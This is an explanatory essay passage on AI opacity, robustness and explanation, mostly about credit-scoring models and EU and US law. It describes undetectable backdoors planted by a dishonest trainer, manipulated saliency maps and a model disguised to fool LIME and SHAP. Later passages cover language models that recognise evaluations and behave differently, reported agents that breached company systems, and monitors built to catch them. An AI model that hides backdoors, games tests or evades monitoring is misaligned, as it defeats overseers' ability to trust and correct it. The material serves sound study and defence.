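The results also limit what efficient programs can certify. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers, and someone finds an undetectable backdoor for it. If an efficient program certifies 99 per cent of the classifiers without backdoors as robust, it must also certify about 99 per cent of the backdoored ones, because otherwise its verdicts could be used to detect the backdoor. But every input to a backdoored classifier has a small change that alters the answer, so those certificates are false. An efficient program that never issues a false certificate must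 therefore refuse to certify almost all the classifiers without backdoors too. Slow verifiers can still prove that a particular small network is robust.

In Humphreys's terms, the classifier is opaque to the bank but not to the company that holds the key. Its opacity comes closer to Müller's deep opacity than anything known about ordinary networks, because the bank could find the answer only through a search that would take far too long. However, the proofs require a dishonest trainer, and the result for a bank that can see every parameter covers only simple networks. The proofs don't show that ordinary training creates such hidden weaknesses, or that opacity caused this one.

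The bank could try to disable the backdoor without finding it, but each method Goldwasser and colleagues consider has a limitation. Further training leaves some backdoors intact. Adding random noise to each application can work only if the bank knows how large the secret changes can be. The bank could also demand proof that the company followed an agreed training procedure, but this is much harder to arrange if the bank is paying for the company's expertise as well as its computers.

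### Explanations that change when the output does not

An explanation can be as fragile as an output. In the staircase's sum network, the output at (0.49, 0.49) is 0.98, and the gradient for each switch is 1. At (0.51, 0.51) the output is also 0.98, and both gradients are −1. Changing each input by 0.02 reverses the explanation but leaves the output the same.

Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, did this to image classifiers. They made barely visible changes to one picture until its saliency map resembled that of another, while the classifier's output stayed nearly constant. They report success against several saliency methods, in tests that included plain gradients and guided backpropagation. Earlier attacks relied on the network's gradients, but this one needed only the network's outputs and the saliency maps.

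An explanation can change and still be correct, as both gradients in the staircase example are. They differ because the network bends sharply between the two points. Sharp bends also make a network easier to attack, so opacity and brittleness seem to share a cause here. A doctor expects a saliency map to hold for any X-ray that looks the same to her, but a map that is faithful to such a network may change between them.

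In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a designer can also disguise a biased model by exploiting the unrealistic inputs on which LIME and SHAP run it. Suppose a lender's model decides real applications by postcode but implausible ones, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job, by income. Most of the altered copies that LIME makes of an application are implausible, so LIME attributes the decision to income and gives postcode no weight, even though the model decided the real application by postcode.

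### Explanations that stop holding after a shift

An explanation that is accurate on one set of data can fail on another. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example in which two inputs always agree, and the model uses one while the explanation refers to the other. Suppose a hospital uses its portable scanner for all bedridden patients and nobody else, and a classifier reports pneumonia whenever it recognises that scanner. The explanation "The classifier reports pneumonia if the patient is bedridden" then predicts every output correctly. At another hospital, where half of all patients get the portable scanner whether or not they are bedridden, the same explanation is right only half the time. This is a serious fault because people often want an explanation to judge whether a model will work somewhere new.

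Lakkaraju and colleagues propose applying adversarial training to the explanation. If $B$ is the model to be explained and $p_\delta$ is the data distribution after every input has shifted by $\delta$, they look for the simple model $E$ that matches $B$ best under the worst shift in a chosen set:

$$\min_{E} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\delta}\big[\,\ell(E(x), B(x))\,\big].$$

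Here $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the two. In practice, they minimise the average mismatch after the worst change to each input, which is at least as large. Suppose that average is at most 0.02 for a model that outputs a score. The explanation is then off by at most 0.02 on average both before and after an allowed change to one feature, so its prediction of the resulting change in score is off by at most 0.04 on average. Ben could use such an explanation when deciding how to improve his application, although the guarantee holds only on average across applicants.

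Lakkaraju and colleagues report that, on data from healthcare, criminal justice and education, their explanations held up much better than those of LIME and SHAP when applied to a different group of people. Their explanations were also at least as faithful on the original data. The method handles fragile explanations well, provided that the real shift resembles one in the chosen set. It doesn't protect against a lender who doesn't want to give a faithful explanation.

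### When the explainer has opposing interests

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish *cooperative contexts*, where everyone involved wants the most useful explanation, from *adversarial contexts*, where their interests conflict. Engineers debugging their own model are in a cooperative context, as is a company developing a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. The context is adversarial when a bank that has refused a loan wants an explanation that the applicant can't challenge, while the applicant may want evidence of discrimination.

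They argue that the bank doesn't need to lie, because it can choose among many defensible explanations. To demonstrate this, they trained a model on Adult-Income, a dataset from the 1994 US census with 12 facts about each person. The model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 and was right 87 per cent of the time. They then explained its prediction for one person with four algorithms: LIME, two versions of SHAP, and DiCE, which scores features using counterfactual explanations. The algorithms' results differed markedly. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, whereas DiCE ranked capital gains first.

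Counterfactual explanations leave the bank just as much choice. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. An applicant can check the one she receives by having the bank run the model again, but she can't tell what the others would have revealed. The bank could tell her that a higher income would have got her the loan without mentioning that a different postcode would have too.

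A regulator could choose the method in advance. This would stop the bank from choosing between LIME and SHAP, but SHAP also needs reference data to compare the applicant with. The loan model from earlier approves scores of at least 0.6. Dana, an applicant with an income of 0.7 and a repayment record of 0.8, scores 0.509, so the bank refuses her.

| Customers used for comparison | Their score | Income's share of the gap | Repayment record's share |
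|---|---|---|---|
| Same income as Dana, perfect record | 0.660 | 0 | −0.151 |
| Top income, same record as Dana | 0.684 | −0.175 | 0 |

The lender can therefore blame the refusal entirely on her repayment record or entirely on her income, using the same model and formula.

Even if a stricter regulator also fixed the reference data and every setting, the bank would still choose the model, and equally accurate models can have different explanations. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a *random forest*, which combines many decision trees. The two models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. A regulator would find it hard to object to the bank's choice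 if both models performed equally well.

Fixing the method still prevents the bank from picking a different explanation for each applicant after seeing the decision, and it makes explanations easier to compare across applicants. But the bank can try several models and adopt the one whose explanations suit it.

An outside examiner could check whether the explanations match the model only by running the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can do that should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for different groups on data she has chosen herself. The argument is strong when applied to examiners, but it doesn't help an applicant who can't run the model and has only the bank's letter. Bordt and colleagues expect that models simple enough to read would be less open to manipulation, though they knew of no research testing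 such models in an adversarial context.

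## What the law requires: explanation and robustness

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act of 2024 both give a credit applicant a right to an explanation. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to give specific reasons. The AI Act also requires robustness, and it lists adversarial inputs, which it calls "adversarial examples", among the threats that developers must deal with.

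Dana, with an income of 0.7 and a repayment record of 0.8, scored 0.509, below the cut-off of 0.6. Suppose the bank has replaced its formula with a neural network that gives the same scores. Nobody can read the rule from the model any more, but the bank can run the model as often as it likes.

### The GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bank may still decide this way if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the applicant has explicitly consented. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant have a person intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. To help them do so, Article 15(1)(h) entitles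 them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that a credit agency can itself make an automated decision even if it only supplies scores to banks. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the score counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. That phrase sets no numerical threshold, so it is hard to tell how much independent thought a loan officer must put in before Article 22 stops applying.

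### The judgment on explanations

In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It refused to tell her more, citing trade secrets. The information it did send suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment the operator had relied on.

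An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency owed CK more information, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, thought she had been told enough. A second court asked an expert what CK needed. The expert listed, among other things, her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave to each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

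In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. They also settled several practical points:

- A complex formula does not count as an explanation, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The complexity of the processing does not excuse a company from explaining it.
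- The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.
- A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national rule that trade secrets normally win is unlawful.

A printout of every calculation in a network therefore fails the test, although Søgaard counts being able to produce one as an advantage that networks have over people. A bank that uses a model for decisions it has to explain is also in breach if nobody can explain them, even if the reason is deep opacity.

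The judges did not require the agency to hand over everything on the expert's list. Their standard also seems to combine two different requirements. The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, which is difficult to establish for a large network. A counterfactual explanation, which the judges thought could be enough, is far easier to produce because it only gives the model's output for one other input.

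### What the bank could tell Dana

The bank runs the network on altered applications and finds that Dana would have passed with a repayment record of 0.93 and the same income, or with an income of 0.86 and the same record. It can include both facts in the letter, along with a list of the data it used. Every statement is true, and the bank has verified the two counterfactuals with two runs, without examining any hidden units. On a natural reading of the judgment, this could satisfy the GDPR. Dana can also use the information, although 0.93 may no longer be enough once the bank retrains the network.

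As Bordt and colleagues would expect, the bank could still leave embarrassing information out of the letter, such as that a different postcode would have changed the decision. The judges did not specify which changes a company has to report, so the postcode might appear only in the list of data, among 40 other items.

A false explanation could also go unnoticed. Dun & Bradstreet's account attracted suspicion because it didn't match the result. If the agency had invented plausible reasons for a refusal, CK would have had no contradiction to point to. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need, and an authority with access to the model could compare the letter with the model's behaviour. But if a false explanation is plausible, Dana has no reason to suspect it and complain.

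### Explanation under the AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest rules on *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it into use under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model has the duties of both.

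Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and robustness, any known circumstances that could affect them and, "where applicable", information that helps explain the output.

A provider can do most of this from test results. It could state, for example, that 12 per cent of past borrowers with scores near 0.6 defaulted, that the network is less accurate for self-employed people, and that retraining often changes the answer for scores within 0.02 of the cut-off. A loan officer could use that information sensibly without knowing how the network calculates its scores. The Act does not settle whether "sufficiently transparent" ever requires more, such as a way to explain individual scores.

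Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of some decisions that deployers base on a high-risk system's output. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a person took part. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

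The bank can explain the system's role from its own rulebook. For instance, the bank might send applications that score between 0.55 and 0.65 to a loan officer and automatically refuse any that score lower. Dana, who scored 0.509, would then learn that nobody looked at her application. The meaning of "main elements" is less clear. They could be the facts that affected the network's score, or just the considerations in the bank's lending policy, such as affordability and past repayment. The bank could write the second kind of explanation without running the network, and it might have little to do with why Dana got her score.

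### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to give reasons since the 1970s, long before neural networks made credit decisions. Under § 1002.9 of the regulation, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either list the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

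The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, states in its official interpretation of this section, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she might not see how it relates to credit risk. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

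The interpretation describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the biggest shortfalls become the reasons. In the lender's points table from earlier, an applicant needs 40 points to pass. Finn has a job, a poor record and a loan, so he scores 20. Suppose that 80 per cent of all applicants have a steady job, half have a clean record and 20 per cent have a loan.

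| Factor | Finn's points | Average, applicants who just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| Repayment record | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Existing loan | −10 | −10 | −2 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, Finn falls short only on his repayment record. Compared with all applicants, he also falls 8 points short on existing loans. The lender may choose either comparison, so his letter could give one reason or two.

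Both methods assume that every factor has its own score, which is true of a points table but not of Dana's network, where the effect of income depends on the repayment record. The bank could use SHAP to divide the gap between her score and those of applicants who just passed, but these applicants can differ a lot. Someone with an income of 0.625 and a perfect record scores exactly 0.6, and so does someone with the top income and a record of about 0.71.

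| Applicants who just passed | Dana's income contributes | Dana's record contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Income 0.625, perfect record | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| Top income, record 0.71 | −0.16 | +0.07 |

Dana's letter will give her repayment record as the reason if most of the bank's borderline customers are like the first, and her income if most are like the second. This is still better than letting the bank pick any comparison it likes. The CFPB accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but for a network like this one there is no obvious result to compare them with.

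The low level of detail also affects which errors matter. A letter that names only "income" doesn't say whether more income would help, so an attribution with the wrong sign might do no harm. An attribution that ranks the factors wrongly would still make the notice inaccurate. For example, Slack and colleagues' disguised model decides by postcode while LIME attributes the decision to income, so it would produce an ordinary-looking letter that breaks the rule.

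Human underwriters can give more precise reasons. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a good current income. The bank doubted that the income would continue, so the journal advises against citing "insufficient income", which would be inaccurate. An underwriter who had that doubt can report it, but if a network penalises temporary contracts, the bank must decide whether to call the reason "income", "employment" or "stability of income".

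### The current status of the American rule

The duty remains in force, but much of the official guidance on applying it to algorithms is gone. A 2022 CFPB circular had warned lenders that they couldn't use technology too complicated or opaque to understand as an excuse. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking a reason on the sample form is enough only if the reason is specific and was actually a principal one.

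The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and doesn't criticise the reasoning in either circular. The National Consumer Law Center, which advises consumer lawyers, pointed out that the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation were unchanged (NCLC, 2025). The interpretation went through a formal process of public comment, so the CFPB can't drop it as easily as the circulars. A lender that used its model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining a decision would still be breaking Regulation B, although the CFPB also announced that it was cutting back enforcement.

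The CFPB has since amended other parts of the regulation through two final rules, from April and May 2026. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* does not describe either as changing the duty to give reasons. The April rule removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that harmed a protected group even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and a legal challenge was still pending in August, according to Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026). The May rule ended the collection of reasons for refusal in the CFPB's small-business lending data.

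These changes make the letter more important. Bordt and colleagues had advised outside examiners to ignore explanations and compare approval rates for different groups. Under the amended regulation, however, the CFPB's reading is that unequal rates alone do not breach the federal credit law. Illinois has adopted its own effects standard for credit decisions.

On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the administration's preferred term for AI. The framework treats credit decisions as one of the higher-risk uses, and examiners may consider whether a bank can explain or trace a system's outputs, as the National Law Review reports in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. But the framework concentrates on generative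 AI and agents, and creates no new requirements. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), stresses that a bank's existing legal duties stay the same when it uses AI. The campaign group Better Markets has complained that the framework ignores the risk of algorithms denying credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026)).

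### Robustness under Article 15

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Computer scientists use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, but the Act separates the two. Article 15(4) covers *robustness* and requires providers to make their systems "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Article 15(5) covers deliberate attacks, which the Act treats as a matter of *cybersecurity*. The article *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the difficulties of applying these provisions.

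Providers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The Act's examples include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The European Commission's *Article 15*, a non-binding summary, also lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers should guard against.

Prevention is only one of the measures in the list. If the law required that no adversarial input succeed, complex classifiers could hardly ever comply. The most robust ImageNet model in Croce and colleagues' ranking still gets about 40 per cent of pictures wrong under attack. A bank that can't stop every attack could still comply, without anyone having to understand the network, by checking documents, looking for clusters of suspicious applications and having a separate program block unusually large loans.

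The Act doesn't specify which changes to an input a system has to withstand. The kind of limit researchers set on pixel changes would make no sense for Dana's application, because if her income and repayment record were both 0.07 higher, she would score 0.604 and the bank should approve her. Any model with a cut-off changes its answer for somebody after a tiny change, so the bank first has to decide which changes shouldn't affect the result, such as the spelling of an employer's name.

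It is also unclear who counts as an attacker. Article 15(5) covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's weaknesses. Suppose Dana learns that the network favours applicants who ask for £10,003 instead of £10,000, so she asks for £10,003. She chose her input to change the outcome, but she told no lies and the bank invited her to apply, so she may not be an unauthorised party. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a dishonest company trains the network and sells use of a backdoor. That company may be the provider rather than a third party.

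The duty to explain can make the duty to resist attacks harder to meet, because a fraudster can also use the counterfactuals in the bank's letters. The bank can't avoid this by refusing to explain, because even a valid trade secret goes to an authority or court, which weighs it against the applicant's right to an explanation. But the bank can check the facts mentioned in its letters more carefully than other facts.

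### Monitoring after release

A network can also stop working well without an attack. Concept shift can occur when interest rates rise, for example, and borrowers with the same income and record may default twice as often. Article 72 therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to run *post-market monitoring*, which involves collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its life and checking that it still meets the legal requirements. Banks may build this into the monitoring that financial law already requires of them.

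Monitoring suits opaque systems because it can compare predictions with outcomes without explaining how the system works. In lending, however, the bank sees outcomes only for the loans it makes. If it approves 6,000 out of 10,000 applicants, it will learn which of the 6,000 repaid, but never whether Dana and the other 3,999 would have. A shift that makes the network approve too many bad loans will show up in the accounts, perhaps a year late, but one that makes it refuse too many good borrowers could go unnoticed indefinitely. The bank could lend to a small random sample of the people its network would refuse and see how many repay, but Article 72 doesn't expressly require this.

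### General-purpose models

A bank might build its system on a large language model from another company. The Act has separate rules for these *general-purpose* models, with extra duties for those that pose *systemic risk*. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The usual estimate is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3, would reach this threshold after about 16 trillion tokens.

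Article 55 requires the makers of such models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. Article 55 sets no minimum score for the adversarial tests. These duties also don't cover whether the model assesses borrowers reliably, since systemic risks are large-scale harms to things like public safety. The company that turns the model into a credit system must ensure that the whole system meets Article 15, usually without access to the model's training data and sometimes without its parameters.

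### Standards and dates

The EU makes words like "appropriate" precise through *harmonised standards*, technical documents that the Commission requests from European standards bodies. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then justify its own tests and thresholds.

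In 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the AI Act's standards by April 2025. The bodies missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures intended to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. If suitable standards don't arrive, the Commission can write common specifications itself.

The delay was a main reason for the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026 that postponed the high-risk requirements. The Commission had proposed to start them once the standards were ready, but the law sets fixed dates, so the requirements will apply even if the standards are late.

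| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Since August 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15, for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| The same articles, for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
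| US Regulation B, § 1002.9 | In force |

Articles 72 and 86 are in a different chapter of the Act from Articles 13 and 15, so a bank shouldn't assume that all four start to apply on the same day.

Until the standards are in place, companies have to interpret Article 15 for themselves. The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS offers one interpretation in its checklist, *Article 15*. The checklist has yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has documented its error rates and completed robustness test reports. A provider can answer yes to both whatever the results. Dana's bank could record that one in five test attacks got a bad application approved and still not learn from the checklist or Article 15 whether that rate is too high.

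## Evidence that can stand in for an explanation

Dana's bank can't explain how its network arrives at a score, but it can show an examiner how often the network has been right. Durán and Formanek argue that reliability can justify believing the result of a computation too long to check step by step, a position they call *computational reliabilism*. They adapted the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works.

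Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is checking that the code solves its equations and that the results match measurements. The others are agreement between different models of the same system, the record of similar methods, and expert judgement. Less of this evidence is available for a neural network than for a climate model. Programmers can check climate code against the equations of physics, but nobody has equations for a creditworthy applicant, so the evidence for a network's reliability comes mostly from the record of similar methods.

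Reliability is measured for a kind of process, but a single run of a network belongs to many kinds. The bank's network might be right 95 per cent of the time on all applications, 85 per cent on those from self-employed people and 10 per cent on those that fraudsters have prepared. Deciding which of these figures applies to a given run is what philosophers call the *generality problem* for reliabilism. It is especially difficult for the bank because it doesn't know which applications come from fraudsters.

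### What a clean test record shows

If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A model with a true failure rate of $p$ passes all 3,000 tests with probability $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about 0.001.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 3,000 tests |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
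| 0.05% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 74% |
| 0.001% | 97% |

A model that always fails on a particular 0.01 per cent of ordinary inputs will therefore probably pass. The 0.1 per cent bound is still correct for ordinary customers, but an adversary who sends only the inputs on which the model fails makes the failure rate 100 per cent.

How far a test result carries over depends on how much the mix of inputs can change. Let $F$ be the set of inputs on which the model fails, $P$ the distribution in the tests and $Q$ the distribution in use. If no input is more than $k$ times as common in use as in the tests, then

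$$Q(F) \le k\,P(F).$$

With $k = 10$, a failure rate below 0.1 per cent in the tests guarantees one below 1 per cent in use, but with $k = 1{,}000$ it guarantees only a rate below 100 per cent. $k$ might stay small if the bank's customers change gradually, but a fraudster who sends the same application repeatedly can make it large. There is no limit on $k$ for inputs that could never have come up in the tests. Robustness certificates cover inputs that an adversary chooses, but only those that differ slightly from a known input.

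The calculation also assumes that the developer tests only one model. A model with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent passes about one time in 20. If a developer builds ten such models and tests each on fresh inputs, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) raise the related objection that developers who keep modifying a language model until it passes a popular test may end up with one that relies on accidental patterns in the test.

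### Tests that a model can recognise

A test is also poor evidence if the model can distinguish it from real use and behaves differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5. People scored 0.92, but newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

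A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does, the effect on the result can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real conversations, recognises 99 per cent of tests and never misbehaves in a test it recognises. It fails only one test in 10,000, so it has the same 74 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. Adding more tests of the same kind would mostly give a more precise estimate of how often it fails tests, rather than how often it misbehaves in real conversations.

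Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and turned on full pollution controls only during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road. Monitoring AI models in real use can likewise reveal what tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing tests had missed and that appeared when staff used a model built for long tasks. The company suspended access and built new tests from those failures. It recommends that tests match the distribution and length of real tasks. Tests based on past failures are an improvement, but an adversary can look for new failures.

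### Whether regulation needs a causal theory

Stanovsky and colleagues argue that regulators can't establish the safety of deep learning in advance unless researchers learn to interpret it. They draw a comparison with crash testing, where a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because Newton's second law implies that a smaller deceleration involves less force. Regulators can therefore use a causal theory to generalise from the crash they observed to other crashes. For a deep network, nobody knows which features of the input matter, so regulators can't choose representative cases.

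Their example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. In the regulator's short list of test questions, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help". A model that refuses whenever it finds this word passes the test but would still answer a child who asked for "instructions for building a bomb".

The toy's test was bad because the regulator made up a handful of questions. If the regulator had instead drawn 3,000 at random from what children actually ask such toys, finding no failures would have put an upper limit on the average failure rate, without any causal theory. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. Their argument is much stronger for requests unlike those in the sample, and for cases where a teenager is trying to get the toy to misbehave.

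Medicine is the standard example of relying on evidence without an explanation. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. He argued that doctors should likewise care more about whether a medical AI system is accurate than whether they can explain it. Randomised trials make it reasonable to use a drug without knowing how it works. If chance alone decides which patients get the drug, a difference in outcomes too large to be luck is evidence that the drug caused it.

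Stanovsky and colleagues reply that drug trials also rely on theory, for example when researchers select patients by weight because it affects the dose. When a drug causes unexpected harm, scientists can revise the theory, whereas deep learning has no theory to revise. But regulators have often managed with very little theory. Thalidomide, which Stanovsky and colleagues cite as a failure of regulation, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The US Food and Drug Administration responded by demanding stricter trials, but it did not require companies to explain how their drugs work. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, under strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. Researchers did not identify the protein through which the drug causes birth defects until 2010.

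The comparison with drugs works best for an AI system with a fixed design, a narrow approved use and nobody trying to make it fail. A pneumonia classifier that a hospital has tested on its own patients comes fairly close. A public chatbot has none of these features, because its developer updates it often and its users choose what to ask. Antibiotics are a better comparison for systems under attack, because bacteria evolve resistance, and an old trial then doesn't prove that the drug still works.

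### Models built to be understood

Developers could avoid the problem by using a model that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that they should do this for important decisions, instead of explaining an opaque model afterwards. She wrote that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are a table of meaningful facts, contrary to the common belief that readable models are necessarily less accurate. One of her examples uses three rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose formula is secret.

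Rudin also argued that if enough different models fit the same data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. In Bordt and colleagues' argument, the bank can choose whichever of these models gives convenient explanations.

Rudin's case is much weaker for photographs and free text, where a raw pixel or word has little meaning by itself. She and her colleagues have built image classifiers that justify a label by matching parts of a picture to parts of training pictures, such as one bird's beak to another's. But these classifiers use a neural network to find the matches, and Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that changes people can hardly see could make such a network match parts that look nothing alike.

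When a readable model is accurate enough, it supports claims about every input, including those an adversary would choose. Under the lender's points table, an applicant without a steady job can get at most 20 of the 40 points she needs. A fraudster therefore can't get a loan without claiming to have a steady job, so the lender knows which document to check most carefully. This helps only if the lender can verify the claim. A readable model also isn't necessarily robust, as the pixel-averaging classifier of Tsipras and colleagues showed, and a fraudster who obtains the points table can read it too.

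### Limiting the inputs

A bank can test an opaque network completely if the network has few enough possible inputs. Dana's network takes two numbers, each between 0 and 1. If the bank rounds them to two decimal places, there are $101 \times 101 = 10{,}201$ possible applications, and a computer can score them all in seconds, leaving no untested application for an adversary to find.

With ten inputs there would be about $10^{20}$ combinations. But if the bank sorts each input into five bands, there are only $5^{10}$, or just under 10 million, and a computer can score them all. The bank loses some accuracy because applicants in the same band are treated the same. Since nobody will read 10 million scores, it also needs another way to judge them, such as checking that a better repayment record never lowers the score. If there are too many combinations to try, formal verification can sometimes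 prove that the model follows such a rule. Neither method would detect that an applicant had lied about her income.

A chatbot has to accept free text, but its developers can limit what its output affects. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) recommend defining the expected inputs and unusual cases at the planning stage. They also suggest splitting a task, where possible, into smaller modules, which they hope will be easier to interpret and monitor. For example, a bank's chatbot could send the payment system only an amount and an account number from an approved list, so that a strange conversation could at worst produce a wrong payment to an approved account.

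### Monitoring and human review

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models that use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every token it produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If an alert indicates a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computation it monitors.

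Monitoring usually detects a failure after it has begun, so it works best when the harm takes time to build up. An hour's delay would be too long for an agent that can make a payment every second. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new monitoring system, which raised an alert well before the agents breached the company's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, though the designers already knew about that attack.

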